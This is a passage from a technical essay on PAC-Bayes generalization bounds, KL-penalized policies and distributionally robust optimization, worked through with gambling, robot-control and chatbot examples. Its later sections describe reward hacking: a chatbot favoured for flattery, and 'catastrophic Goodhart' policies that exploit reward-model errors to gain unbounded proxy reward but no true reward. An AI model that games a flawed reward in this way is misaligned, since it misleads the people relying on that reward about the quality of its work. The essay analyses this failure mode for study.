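E_S E_P[exp(η(L − L̂))] ≤ exp(η²/(8n))

The final step is Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exponential average under P is therefore at most exp(η²/(8n))/δ. Substituting this into the first inequality and dividing by η gives the bound:

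E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/η + η/(8n)

The PAC-Bayes bound holds for all distributions Q over hypotheses at once. Its KL term accounts for choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data. If the prior gives equal weight to M hypotheses and the learner settles on one of them, the KL term is log M. In Alquier's example, the best of 100 classifiers misclassifies 26 percent of 1,000 cases, and the bound limits its true error rate to 32.2 percent with 95 percent confidence.

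The bound can also be useless. Alquier applies it to a small neural network with about a million weights, each either 1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. Even if the network classifies every training image correctly, the formula only limits its error rate to about 5.9, when no error rate can exceed 1. (The tutorial prints 13.58, but the conclusion is the same.)

### The Gibbs posterior and its counterpart in choice

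For a given η, the learner gets the lowest bound by minimizing E_Q[L̂] + KL(Q‖P)/η. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the minimizer is

Q(h) = P(h) exp(−η L̂(h)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the Gibbs posterior, an exponential tilt of the prior toward low observed loss. Replace hypotheses with actions, the prior with π0 and the observed loss with minus the proxy reward, and it becomes the KL-penalized policy with β = 1/η. The proxy error is then e = L − L̂, the amount by which the sample flatters an action.

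The average overfitting of the Gibbs posterior has an exact formula. *Generalization Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms via the Worst-Case Data-Generating Probability Measure* (Zou, Perlaza and colleagues, 2023) gives a new proof of this earlier result. Averaged over samples, the true loss exceeds the observed loss by the temperature, 1/η, times the sum of two divergences. One is the average KL divergence of the posterior for a particular sample from the posterior averaged over all samples, and the other is the same divergence with its arguments swapped. Their sum measures how much the learner's choice depends on the sample she drew.

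Zou and colleagues also compare the learner's tilt of the models with the adversary's tilt of the data. They express the overfitting of any fixed model in terms of divergences from the worst distribution in a KL ball. They leave a deeper connection between the two tilts to later work.

Replacing hypotheses with actions often describes an agent poorly. Hoeffding's step needs n independent losses for every hypothesis. Spam filtering provides these because one labeled email shows whether each possible rule would have classified it correctly. An agent usually observes the loss only for the action it took. If a chatbot's records contain 10,000 plain replies and three flattering ones, the sampling error for flattery depends on only the three flattering replies.

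One remedy is to treat a whole policy as the hypothesis. Tang and colleagues do this in their bound for RLHF, where P and Q are distributions over the language model's parameters, so KL(Q‖P) no longer measures how far the model's responses have moved from π0. If a developer tests 100 saved versions of a model on fresh prompts and keeps the best one, the KL term is log 100, about 4.6, however much those versions' responses differ from π0's. In their bound, the usual penalty on responses is part of the objective that the developer estimates from samples, and a larger β makes that estimate noisier. The sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, where τ is the size at which developers cut off extreme log-probability ratios.

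A small KL(Q‖P) keeps the responses close, because the policies obtained by averaging over Q and over P can't diverge by more than Q and P do. But close responses don't imply a small KL(Q‖P), since models with different parameters can give identical responses. So the penalty that language-model developers use is not the complexity term in this kind of bound, even though both are KL divergences from a starting point.

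KL divergence also does not depend on which hypotheses resemble each other. As *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes, relabeling the hypotheses in the same way under the prior and the posterior leaves the bound unchanged. In *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026) replace KL with distances that can take similarity into account, such as the Wasserstein distance.

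### A limit proved and a limit assumed

The robustness argument and the PAC-Bayes proof begin with the same inequality and need the same thing to finish, a limit on E_π0[exp(e/β)]. For sampling error, Hoeffding's lemma and Markov's inequality provide it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_π0[exp(e/β)] ≤ exp(1/(8nβ²))/δ

A KL-penalized policy has the best worst-case reward over all errors whose exponential average is at most some constant C, and this inequality puts the actual error in such a set. For 100 records, 95 percent confidence and β = 0.0125, C is about 60,000, but this lowers the guaranteed reward by only β log C, or 0.14. With 10,000 records and β = 0.00125, C is the same and the reduction is 0.014.

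The robustness argument shows what the policy guarantees if the error is in the uncertainty set, but the designer has to supply a reason to think that it is. For errors due to a small sample, PAC-Bayes is the better argument because it replaces an assumption about the proxy with a theorem about averages.

The theorem doesn't help with lasting errors. If the gambler's records come from the old machine and the new one wins only half the time, the error for playing includes 0.4 that is the same in every sample, so averaging over samples doesn't cancel it. It multiplies that action's exponential moment by exp(0.4/β), which is exp(32) at β = 0.0125 and exp(320) at β = 0.00125. If the designer lowers β as old records accumulate, the policy becomes more exposed to the one error that the designer can't detect from those records.

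### How the coefficient changes with more data

For a posterior with a KL divergence of 5 from the prior and a confidence level of 95 percent, the bound exceeds the observed loss by about 8/η + η/(8n), since log 20 is about 3. This gap is smallest at η = 8√n, where it equals 2/√n.

| Records n | Best η | Coefficient 1/η | Gap at the best η | Gap if η stays at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
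| 1,000 | 253 | 0.0040 | 0.063 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.00125 | 0.020 | 0.10 |

With a hundred times more data, a learner can justify a penalty one tenth as large. Keeping the original penalty wastes most of the benefit of the extra data, as the last column shows. Relaxing the penalty too early is worse, because the bound can become meaningless. With 100 records and η = 800, the gap is 1.01, but losses can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

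An intermediate penalty is best here because the losses are bounded. Tilting harder can't bring the observed loss below that of the best hypothesis, but it increases the term η/(8n) without limit. Gaussian rewards are unbounded, so an intermediate β was never best for them.

The best η depends on the sample through KL(Q‖P), but the learner can't simply compute it after seeing the data. For each η, the bound may fail on up to 5 percent of samples, so if she compares many values afterward, she may pick one for which it has failed. She can fix η in advance, or choose from a grid of m values if she replaces log(1/δ) with log(m/δ) in the bound. Alquier prefers a grid of powers of e between 1 and n to an evenly spaced one. With 10,000 records, this grid has ten values, and the gap in the example rises only from 0.020 to 0.023.

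This rule is easy to break, and Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point to two earlier papers that optimized the parameter after seeing the data without accounting for that choice. They also prove a version of another of Catoni's bounds that holds for every value of the parameter at once. Covering every value has the same effect as adding to the KL divergence a logarithmic term of at most 5.0 for 10,000 records. From this version they derive a bound that is minimized by a Gibbs posterior whose temperature depends on the data.

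A penalty against lasting error has no reason to shrink with n. Let b be the part of the error that would remain with unlimited data, and suppose the designer is willing to assume that E_P[exp(b/β₀)] ≤ 1 for some β₀. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to each part of the error separately gives

E_Q[loss in use] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + (β₀ + 1/η) KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)/η + η/(8n)

The two coefficients add. The designer sets β₀ by judgment, while the data determine the other coefficient, which shrinks toward zero as records accumulate. With β₀ = 0.01, the sum is 0.0225 for 100 records and 0.01125 for 10,000, and it never falls below 0.01.

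Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, arrive at a coefficient of the same form from Bayesian statistics. They assume that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of clean data that follow the model. Instead of conditioning on the exact records, they condition on the clean data lying within some KL divergence of them, with an exponentially distributed radius whose mean is 1/α. The result is approximately Bayes's rule with the likelihood raised to a fractional power. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, Bayes's rule is the Gibbs posterior with η = n, and their version has

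1/η = 1/n + 1/α

The floor under the coefficient is the expected radius of the KL neighborhood.

Miller and Dunson's simplest example tests whether an experiment succeeds with probability exactly one half, when corruption makes it appear to succeed 51 percent of the time. Allowing for a distortion of about 2 percentage points gives α = 1,250. By their formulas, if the observed frequency is exactly 0.51, the ordinary posterior probability that the true rate is one half falls from 0.92 after 10,000 trials to less than one in a million after 100,000. Under the modified rule, it stays near 0.96 in both cases. If the observed frequency is 0.56, well beyond the allowance, the modified probability drops to about 0.003. The drawback is that some uncertainty remains however much data arrives, and Miller and Dunson acknowledge that this is excessive when the corruption is smaller than expected.

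### What the guarantee requires

The learner can compute every term of a PAC-Bayes bound: the observed loss, the divergence from the prior, the sample size, the confidence level and η. To compute the robustness guarantee, she would have to know the true reward of π0's actions or assume a value for C. The penalty's coefficient also follows from the PAC-Bayes derivation.

The prior must not depend on the sample. A supervised fine-tuned model can serve as the prior if its developers finished it before collecting the human comparisons. If they later adopt the newly trained policy as π0 and reuse the same comparisons, the exchange of averages in the proof is no longer valid. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) mentions that a prior fitted to earlier data is also permitted.

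New cases must also come from the same distribution as the sample. This fails when the casino changes the machine. Apart from random noise, the recorded loss must match the loss that matters, and it doesn't when a reward model overrates flattery. Tang and colleagues use a separate term for reward-model error. It is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a factor that equals 1 when the prompts and responses still follow that distribution and increases as they move away from it.

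Even when all the conditions hold, the derived coefficient minimizes an upper bound, which may be far from the true loss. Alquier warns that an η chosen from a loose bound is likely to perform poorly. The theorem also covers learners who use no penalty. With 100 hypotheses, a uniform prior and 10,000 records, a learner who picks the hypothesis with the lowest observed loss gets a gap of 0.0195. The penalty matters when the hypotheses are too numerous for the sample and the prior favors good ones. Otherwise, the generalization argument gives little reason to prefer a KL-penalized policy to plain maximization.

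### Robust bounds for robot control

Robot control avoids the problem of missing records, because engineers can simulate every policy in every recorded environment. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treat each policy as a hypothesis and each environment as a case. In one experiment, a simulated wheeled robot used distance readings to steer around cylindrical obstacles. They put a uniform prior on 50 policies. Using 100 random obstacle fields for training, they guaranteed a collision rate of at most 0.178 with 99 percent confidence, while the actual rate, estimated from 100,000 new fields, was 0.087. With 10,000 training fields, the guarantee was 0.096 and the actual rate 0.083.

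They then allowed the environments to change. One KL divergence still measures the distance from the prior over policies. A second limits how far the new distribution of environments, D′, can be from the training distribution D. If KL(D′‖D) ≤ ρ, the Donsker–Varadhan formula with a temperature of 1 gives

E_D′[cost] ≤ ρ + log E_D[exp(cost)]

and an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, applied to the exponential of the cost, limits the last term. To test this, they trained policies on mostly small obstacles and tested them on larger ones. The average radius increased by 0.11 meters, and the KL divergence between the two distributions was at most 0.0819.

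| Training environments | Ordinary guarantee, training distribution | Robust guarantee, ρ = 0.0819 | Actual collision rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.238 | 0.080 |
| 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.080 |

With 500 or 1,000 environments, the ordinary guarantee is loose enough to exceed the collision rate even after the change. With 5,000 or more, it is tighter, so it falls below that rate and no longer holds. The robust guarantee holds in every case, but even unlimited training data couldn't push it below about 17 percent. The policies collided in about 5.6 percent of training-type environments, and 17 percent is roughly the highest rate in a KL ball of radius 0.0819 around that figure.

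The robust calculation changes the guarantee but not the policy. When the cost is either 0 or 1, exp(cost) equals 1 + (e − 1) × cost, so the robust bound is an increasing function of the ordinary one, and the same distribution over policies minimizes both. This agrees with Hu and Hong's result on failure probabilities.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that the penalty for robustness in this bound is a constant, the same for every policy. They keep KL divergence for the distribution over controllers but use the 1-Wasserstein distance for the disturbances that the controllers face. This distance is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let s be a controller's sensitivity, the most its loss can change per unit of change in the disturbance. A shift of size w then raises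 its expected loss by at most ws, and the bound becomes

E_Q[worst-case loss] ≤ E_Q[L̂ + ws] + √(2 E_Q[σ²] (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1))

Here σ bounds the random variation of the controller's loss and replaces the requirement that losses lie between 0 and 1. The square-root term shrinks as the sample grows, but the term ws does not, and it favors controllers that amplify disturbances less.

Herceg and Antunes tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables and a horizon of ten steps. They set the radius w to 0.08 and shifted the mean of the disturbances by an amount within it. The ordinary bound fell below the average loss at every sample size, while the robust bound stayed above it. The robust controller also had a lower average loss than the ordinary one after the shift. Because they chose the shift to fit inside the ball, the experiment confirms the theorem and shows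 the benefit of robustness when the designer guesses the size of the change correctly.

Their objection applies to Majumdar and colleagues' formula more than to KL balls in general. The penalty is constant because the formula fixes the temperature at 1. With the best temperature for each controller, a KL ball of radius ρ raises the expected loss by at most σ√(2ρ), which depends on the controller. In Herceg and Antunes's experiment, each component of the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.02, so shifting the mean by the full 0.08 produces a KL divergence of 8. The two penalties are equal at that radius, but it is about a hundred times the radius in the obstacle experiment. Neither paper estimates its radius from data, and in both experiments the designers knew the shift in advance.

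## The size and direction of the KL ball

A robust guarantee covers only the distributions in the ball. At a radius of 0.1, the gambler's worst case of 0.743 holds for any machine that wins at least 74.3 percent of the time. If the casino installs one that wins half the time, its KL divergence from the reference distribution is 0.51, and the guarantee no longer applies. A radius of 0.51 would cover that machine, but the gambler would then value a ticket on the old one at only 0.5. She needs to justify the radius she picks, and the number of plays she has recorded only partly does so.

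She must also decide which distribution comes first in the divergence. So far the alternative Q has come first, which is why the worst case is an exponential tilt. A theorem about learning from data supports the opposite order.

### Confidence regions

Suppose the reference is the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each outcome its observed frequency in n independent records. If the true distribution Q has d possible outcomes and n is large, 2n KL(P̂‖Q) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of d − 1 squared standard normal variables). So does 2n KL(Q‖P̂). A ball of radius

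ρ = c/(2n)

therefore contains the true distribution with probability of about 0.95 if c is the 95th percentile of that chi-squared distribution. Ben-Tal and co-authors set the radius this way for φ-divergences, the family that averages a convex function φ of the likelihood ratio. Their general formula has an extra factor for the curvature of φ at 1, which is 1 for KL.

For the gamble, c is 3.84 and the radius after n plays is 1.92/n, which is 0.19 after ten plays and 0.0019 after 1,000. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to about 19 plays.

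If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case expected reward is a lower bound on the true expected reward for every decision at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this holds however complicated the set of decisions is. But the radius grows with the number of outcomes. With 1,000 possible outcomes and 10,000 records, c is about 1,074 and the radius is 0.054. By the square-root rule for small balls, this lowers the expected reward by about a third of a standard deviation, although the standard error of the average is only 0.01 standard deviations.

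The method fails for continuous distributions. P̂ puts all its mass on n points that each have probability zero under the true distribution, so both divergences are infinite and no finite radius is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. Hu and Hong acknowledge that there may be no practical guideline for choosing the radius. They cite Ben-Tal and co-authors for the finite case, but have no such result for the continuous case and leave it to future research.

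### Empirical likelihood

If a gambler only cares about expected reward, the ball need only contain some distribution whose expected reward is no higher than the true one, rather than the true distribution itself. Art Owen's empirical likelihood theorem of 1988 shows how large the ball must be. Let D be the smallest KL(P̂‖Q) among all distributions Q on the observed points with the true expected reward. Then 2nD approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whether the data have two possible values or infinitely many.

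A radius of 1.92/n is therefore enough for a 95 percent confidence interval around the expected reward. Substituting it into the square-root rule gives a reduction of

σ√(2 × 1.92/n) = 1.96 σ/√n

which is the margin in the textbook confidence interval. With 10,000 records it is about 0.02 standard deviations, a seventeenth of what the confidence region required in the example with 1,000 outcomes.

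Lam extended this calibration to the value of the best decision, and Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong extended it to a broader class of φ-divergences. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Lam's bound is the least conservative at a fixed confidence level as the sample grows. This is no reason to prefer KL, because other divergences give the same first-order margin once their radii are scaled properly. The guarantee is only approximate in small samples, and He and Lam have derived corrections for the remaining error.

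When the radius shrinks at the rate 1/n, the robust correction is comparable in size to sampling noise. If the radius shrinks faster, the correction becomes negligible next to the noise, and the decision behaves like one based on the plain average. If it shrinks more slowly, the correction outweighs the noise.

The radii from confidence regions and empirical likelihood both measure sampling error and shrink as the sample grows, much as the PAC-Bayes coefficient does. Neither protects against a switch to a different machine. After 1,000 plays on the old machine, the worst case is 0.881, whatever the odds on the new one.

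### Detection-error probabilities

In 2003 Anderson, Hansen and Sargent proposed judging an alternative model by how often someone with a limited record would confuse it with the reference model P. The modeler picks a penalty λ and computes the worst-case distribution Q. She simulates many records of the same length as the real one, half from P and half from Q, and assigns each to whichever model makes it more likely. The share of records assigned to the wrong model is the detection-error probability. It is one half when the two models are identical and falls toward zero as they become easier to tell apart. The modeler lowers λ until the probability reaches a level she considers reasonable, such as 10 or 20 percent.

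At a radius of 0.1, the worst case for a machine that wins with probability 0.9 is a machine that wins with probability 0.743. The detection-error probability for these two machines is 25 percent after 10 plays, 11 percent after 33 and about 2 percent after 100. So a gambler who has seen 10 plays can reasonably worry that the machine is the worse one, but she has much less reason to worry after 100 plays with 90 wins.

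For small departures, the detection-error probability is approximately the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −√(nρ/2). Setting this to 10 percent gives a radius of about 3.3/n, which shrinks at the same rate as the confidence radius. But the detection-error approach allows more kinds of alternatives, including plays that depend on one another or a win rate that drifts, as long as these would leave too little trace in the record. A long record doesn't always make such alternatives detectable. Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, construct Markov chains, processes in which each outcome depends on the previous one, that are arbitrarily hard to tell apart using a finite dataset.

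Detection-error probabilities therefore measure plausible misspecification only if it was already present when the data were collected. Old records, however many there are, contain no information about a machine installed yesterday. For this risk, n should be the number of times the gambler would play the new machine before noticing the change and stopping. If she reviews her results every 33 plays, a radius of 0.1 is about right at the 10 percent level, and it doesn't shrink as old records accumulate.

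Even then, a change that is easy to detect can happen. After ten plays, the detection-error probability for a machine that wins half the time is about 6 percent, so a 10 percent threshold would exclude it. The casino could install it anyway, and the gambler would lose money until she noticed. Evidence of how much machines changed in earlier replacements would be a more direct guide to choosing the radius.

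### The least conservative estimate

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) starts from an estimation problem rather than a ball. A decision maker sees n independent records and reports one number as the expected reward of a decision. She is disappointed if the true expected reward is lower than the number she reported. (The paper uses costs, so the signs here are reversed.) If she reports the sample average, she is disappointed about half the time, even in large samples, because the average is about as likely to be too high as too low.

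They require the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as exp(−ρn), to leading order in the exponent, whatever the true distribution. Then they look for the highest estimate that meets this requirement. The candidates are all continuous functions of the empirical distribution, most of which have nothing to do with an adversary. The unique solution is

min { E_Q[r] : KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ ρ }

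For every possible dataset, this estimate is at least as high as any other that meets the requirement. It is a worst case over a KL ball, but with the reference distribution as the first argument of the KL divergence. We call this the reversed ball, and the one with Q first the tilting ball.

The order of the arguments comes from Sanov's theorem, a basic result in large deviations theory. For finitely many outcomes, the probability that n draws from Q have frequencies close to P̂ is roughly exp(−n KL(P̂‖Q)). So KL(P̂‖Q) measures how surprising the observed data would be if Q were true. The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P̂), measures how surprising frequencies like Q would be if P̂ were true, which is not what someone who has already observed P̂ needs to know.

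If the true distribution Q is in the reversed ball around P̂, the estimate can't exceed the true expected reward. Disappointment therefore requires KL(P̂‖Q) > ρ, and by Sanov's theorem the probability of this shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ρn).

For the other half, suppose a rival estimate is higher for some dataset P̂₀. Then some distribution Q has an expected reward below the rival estimate and a divergence KL(P̂₀‖Q) below ρ. Because the rival estimate is continuous, if Q is the true distribution, the estimate exceeds the true expected reward whenever the data are close to P̂₀. The probability of such data shrinks only at the rate KL(P̂₀‖Q), which is too slow to meet the requirement.

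Van Parys and colleagues also show that, for finite samples, the probability of disappointment is at most (n + 1)^d exp(−ρn), where d is the number of outcomes. At a radius of 0.1, this guarantees a probability below 5 percent for the gamble after 127 plays. The bound is loose, since a normal approximation puts the probability below 3 percent after 19 plays. With 1,000 outcomes, the same guarantee would require about 117,000 records.

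The theorem also applies to choosing a decision, not just estimating its value. Among all rules whose disappointment decays fast enough, maximizing the worst case over the reversed ball gives the highest reported value for the chosen decision. The theorem compares only reported values, so it doesn't show that the robust decision earns more than a less cautious one.

Li and colleagues apply a generalization of the theorem to records from a Markov chain. The divergence then compares the observed transition probabilities with those of the model, weighting each state by how often it occurs. For independent records, this divergence reduces to ordinary KL divergence. The ball is no longer convex, so they develop an algorithm to search it.

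### A radius that never shrinks

In this theorem, the radius sets the rate at which the chance of disappointment decays, not a confidence level. A gambler who insists on ρ = 0.1 and wins 90 percent of her plays will report 0.718 after a hundred plays and also after a million. After a million, her chance of disappointment is around exp(−100,000), far smaller than anyone could need. Kuhn and colleagues note that estimates with a fixed radius never converge to the true value. Bennouna and Van Parys restore convergence by requiring only a slower decay. For Markov chains, Li and colleagues prove convergence if the radius tends to zero but is always at least d/n, where d is the number of states.

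The theorem assumes that the records and the future rewards come from the same distribution, so it doesn't justify relying on a constant radius for protection against a change of machine. The radius doesn't shrink as records accumulate, but 0.1 may still be too small for a new machine, and the reversed ball may have the wrong shape for one.

### The dual of the reversed ball

The reversed ball has a dual of its own, and a short argument shows where it comes from. Let a be any number no greater than the lowest possible reward, and let L(x) = Q(x)/P̂(x) for each observed outcome x. For every Q in the reversed ball,

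E_Q[r − a] ≥ E_P̂[L (r − a)] ≥ exp(E_P̂[log L] + E_P̂[log(r − a)]) ≥ exp(−ρ + E_P̂[log(r − a)])

The first step drops outcomes that never occurred in the data, whose contribution can't be negative. The second holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The third uses the fact that E_P̂[log L] equals −KL(P̂‖Q), which is at least −ρ. Adding a to both ends gives a lower bound on the expected reward, and the best choice of a makes it exact:

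min { E_Q[r] : KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ ρ } = max over a ≤ r_min of { a + exp(−ρ) exp(E_P̂[log(r − a)]) }

where r_min is the lowest possible reward. The general duality theorem for φ-divergences that Kuhn and colleagues prove reduces to this formula once one of its two variables is eliminated.

The last factor is the geometric mean of r − a. In the dual of the tilting ball, the exponential is inside the expectation and the logarithm outside. Here it is the other way around, so the dual isn't a log-moment-generating function. The second inequality in the argument is exact only if L(r − a) is constant, which means that the worst distribution gives each observed outcome the probability

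Q(x) = b P̂(x)/(r(x) − a)

for some constant b. The adversary divides by the shifted reward, whereas under the tilting ball it multiplies by exp(−r/λ).

For the running gamble at a radius of 0.1, the best a is −0.393 and the worst-case winning probability is 0.718, compared with 0.743 for the tilting ball. With only two outcomes, any change in the odds is an exponential tilt, so the difference in form appears only in gambles with more outcomes. The table uses a gamble with three prizes and gives the factor by which each adversary multiplies each probability at a radius of 0.1.

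| Reward | Reference probability | Factor, tilting ball | Factor, reversed ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.42 | 2.71 |

In the tilting ball, each drop of 0.5 in the reward multiplies the factor by 1.77. In the reversed ball, the first drop multiplies it by 1.56 and the second by 2.28, so no exponential tilt could produce these factors. The adversary in the reversed ball puts more weight on the worst prize, which lowers the worst-case expected reward to 0.669, compared with 0.689 in the tilting ball.

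### Outcomes never observed

KL(P̂‖Q) is an average over the observed data, so outcomes that never occurred contribute nothing to it directly. Giving them total probability m raises the divergence only because it leaves less for the observed outcomes. If Q multiplies every observed probability by 1 − m, the divergence is −log(1 − m). The reversed ball of radius ρ can therefore move up to 1 − exp(−ρ) of the probability to unseen outcomes, or 9.5 percent when ρ = 0.1. The tilting ball can't move any there, because KL(Q‖P̂) would be infinite.

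Van Parys and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in the tilting ball when P̂ comes from data. An outcome can have positive probability and still be missing from a finite record, so the tilting ball may leave out many distributions that could have produced the data. A distribution in the reversed ball can give positive probability to outcomes that weren't observed, but it can't give zero probability to one that was.

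The table compares the worst-case winning probabilities at a radius of 0.1 when the gambler knows that both a win and a loss are possible.

| Share of plays won | Tilting ball | Reversed ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 0.919 | 0.872 |
| 0.9 | 0.743 | 0.718 |
| 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.287 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.017 |

When the record contains only wins, the reversed ball still allows a winning probability as low as exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. For a long shot, the reversed ball is the less cautious of the two, because it excludes a winning probability of zero once the record contains a win.

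The formula depends on r_min, the lowest possible reward, so the designer has to specify which outcomes are possible. The designer can't read r_min off the data, because that reward may never have occurred.

### Where the two balls agree

If every possible outcome has occurred, the reversed ball follows the same square-root rule as the tilting ball, to first order in √ρ. Van Parys and colleagues conclude that data with a small spread are more valuable, because the same rate of decay then requires less caution. They also suggest that their theorem may help explain the popularity of chi-squared balls and of estimates that subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, since both agree with the reversed ball to first order.

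The difference first appears in the next term, which depends on skewness and is exactly twice as large for the reversed ball. The gamble has a long lower tail, so this term is negative and the reversed ball is more conservative. When the upper tail is longer, the reversed ball is less conservative, as it is for the long shot in the table.

At the small radii needed to account for sampling error, the direction therefore hardly matters once every outcome has occurred. After 1,000 plays with 900 wins, a radius of 0.0019 gives a worst-case win probability of 0.881 for the tilting ball and 0.880 for the reversed one. A gambler who uses the exponential formula because it is easier to compute loses almost nothing. But she can't justify the exponential by citing the optimality theorem, because the worst-case distribution in that theorem is a different one.

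The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent's own penalty, because its KL divergence compares distributions over outcomes that the decision maker doesn't control. A designer who copied the theorem's direction would penalize KL(π0‖π) instead of KL(π‖π0). The optimal policy would then be proportional to π0(a)/(c − r(a)) for some constant c, and the chatbot with β = 1 would flatter with probability 0.45 instead of 0.40.

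A change of machine might require a larger radius, at which the two balls can differ substantially, but the theorem's assumption of an unchanged distribution no longer holds in that case. The choice between the balls then depends on what kind of change the designer expects, especially whether it could produce outcomes that aren't in the records.

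## Heavy tails, unseen outcomes and other divergences

A KL ball can handle rare outcomes badly in two opposite ways. If the reference distribution P makes extreme losses slightly too likely, the adversary can make the expected loss infinite at any positive radius. If P rules them out, the adversary can't use them, even if a change of machine makes them likely. The same two cases arise for a KL-penalized agent, with overrated actions in place of extreme losses.

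### One tail condition for the adversary and the agent

Let the loss be Y = −r. The dual of the worst case contains E_P[exp(Y/λ)], and the derivation assumed that this expectation is finite for every λ. Hu and Hong require it to be finite for at least one λ, and they call a loss that meets this condition light-tailed on the right. Normal and exponential losses meet it because the probability of a loss above y shrinks at least exponentially as y grows, but lognormal losses and losses with a power-law tail do not.

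The condition is also necessary. To prove this, Hu and Hong ignore all losses above some level, so that the loss is bounded and the dual applies. If the condition fails, the worst case over the ball grows without limit as they raise that level, for any positive radius.

If a loss is exponential with mean 1, its tilts toward higher losses are exponential with a higher mean m and a KL divergence of m − 1 − log m, so at a radius of 0.1 the worst-case expected loss is 1.52. A loss that is always at least 1 and exceeds each y ≥ 1 with probability 1/y³ also has a moderate mean (1.5) and standard deviation (0.87), but its worst-case expected loss is infinite at every positive radius.

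The agent's best attainable value is β log E_π0[exp(r/β)]. If the proxy reward r has a heavy upper tail under π0, this value is infinite for every β and the penalized objective has no maximum. Replacing r with the proxy error e gives the error term in the lower bound on the true reward. A heavy-tailed error therefore makes that bound minus infinity, and the set of errors defined by C excludes this error for every constant C.

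Even if the proxy reward has a light tail, the KL-penalized value can be infinite when β is too small. For an exponential proxy reward with mean 1, it is infinite whenever β is 1 or less. Capping the divergence instead of penalizing it would keep the expected proxy reward finite in this case.

### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no divergence

An infinite objective doesn't show that the agent will do badly, since the true reward might rise along with the proxy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, construct policies for which it doesn't. Let S(t) be the probability that the proxy reward exceeds t under π0. The new policy raises this probability to c/t for some constant c and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities unchanged. The extra weight falls on rewards of at least t, so it adds at least c to the expected proxy reward in the limit. Its divergence from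 π0 is approximately

(c/t) log( (c/t) / S(t) )

If the tail is exponential, log(1/S(t)) grows in proportion to t and cancels the t in the denominator. If the tail is heavier, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero. The table compares the power-law tail 1/t³ with the exponential tail for c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Divergence, power-law tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
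|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.151 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the policy with the power-law tail raises the expected proxy reward from 1.5 to about 16.5. A larger c would raise it further, and the divergence would still be negligible at a high enough threshold.

If the true reward has a light upper tail, it can't keep rising with the proxy. By the square-root rule, a small divergence can raise its average by at most about √(2 KL) standard deviations, which is 0.07 in the second row and 0.008 in the third. As the divergence goes to zero, the agent can still get arbitrarily high proxy reward, but no more true reward than π0 provides. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

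The construction also applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of whole responses can be expressed as a set of next-token probabilities, so a model could in principle implement it exactly.

Training need not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other kinds of policy also score highly. Under a fixed β, they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow without limit, and the true reward might grow with them. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. An agent trained this way can make an exploit more extreme and offset the added divergence by using the exploit less often or by letting its ordinary responses get worse. Once the expected score is large, the agent loses less from worse responses. Kwa and colleagues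 present this argument as informal.

### When light tails are enough

Let the proxy reward be V + e, where V is the true reward and e is the error. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and e are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the expected true reward of the KL-penalized policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The tilt multiplies each action's probability by exp((V + e)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(e/β). When the error e is independent of the true reward V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. V therefore shifts exactly as it would under a perfect proxy with the same β, and the error only adds to the divergence. Suppose V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. At a divergence of 5, a perfect proxy raises the expected true reward by 3.16. An independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 3 reduces the gain to 1, but it can't turn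 the gain into a loss.

The limit also requires tails lighter than any exponential, such as Gaussian tails. If the error has an exponential tail, the objective becomes infinite before β reaches zero.

In practice, a reward model's errors are probably not independent of a response's true quality. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, yet Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall as the proxy reward rose. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because error and quality are dependent. Responses that exploit a reward model's errors often have features people dislike.

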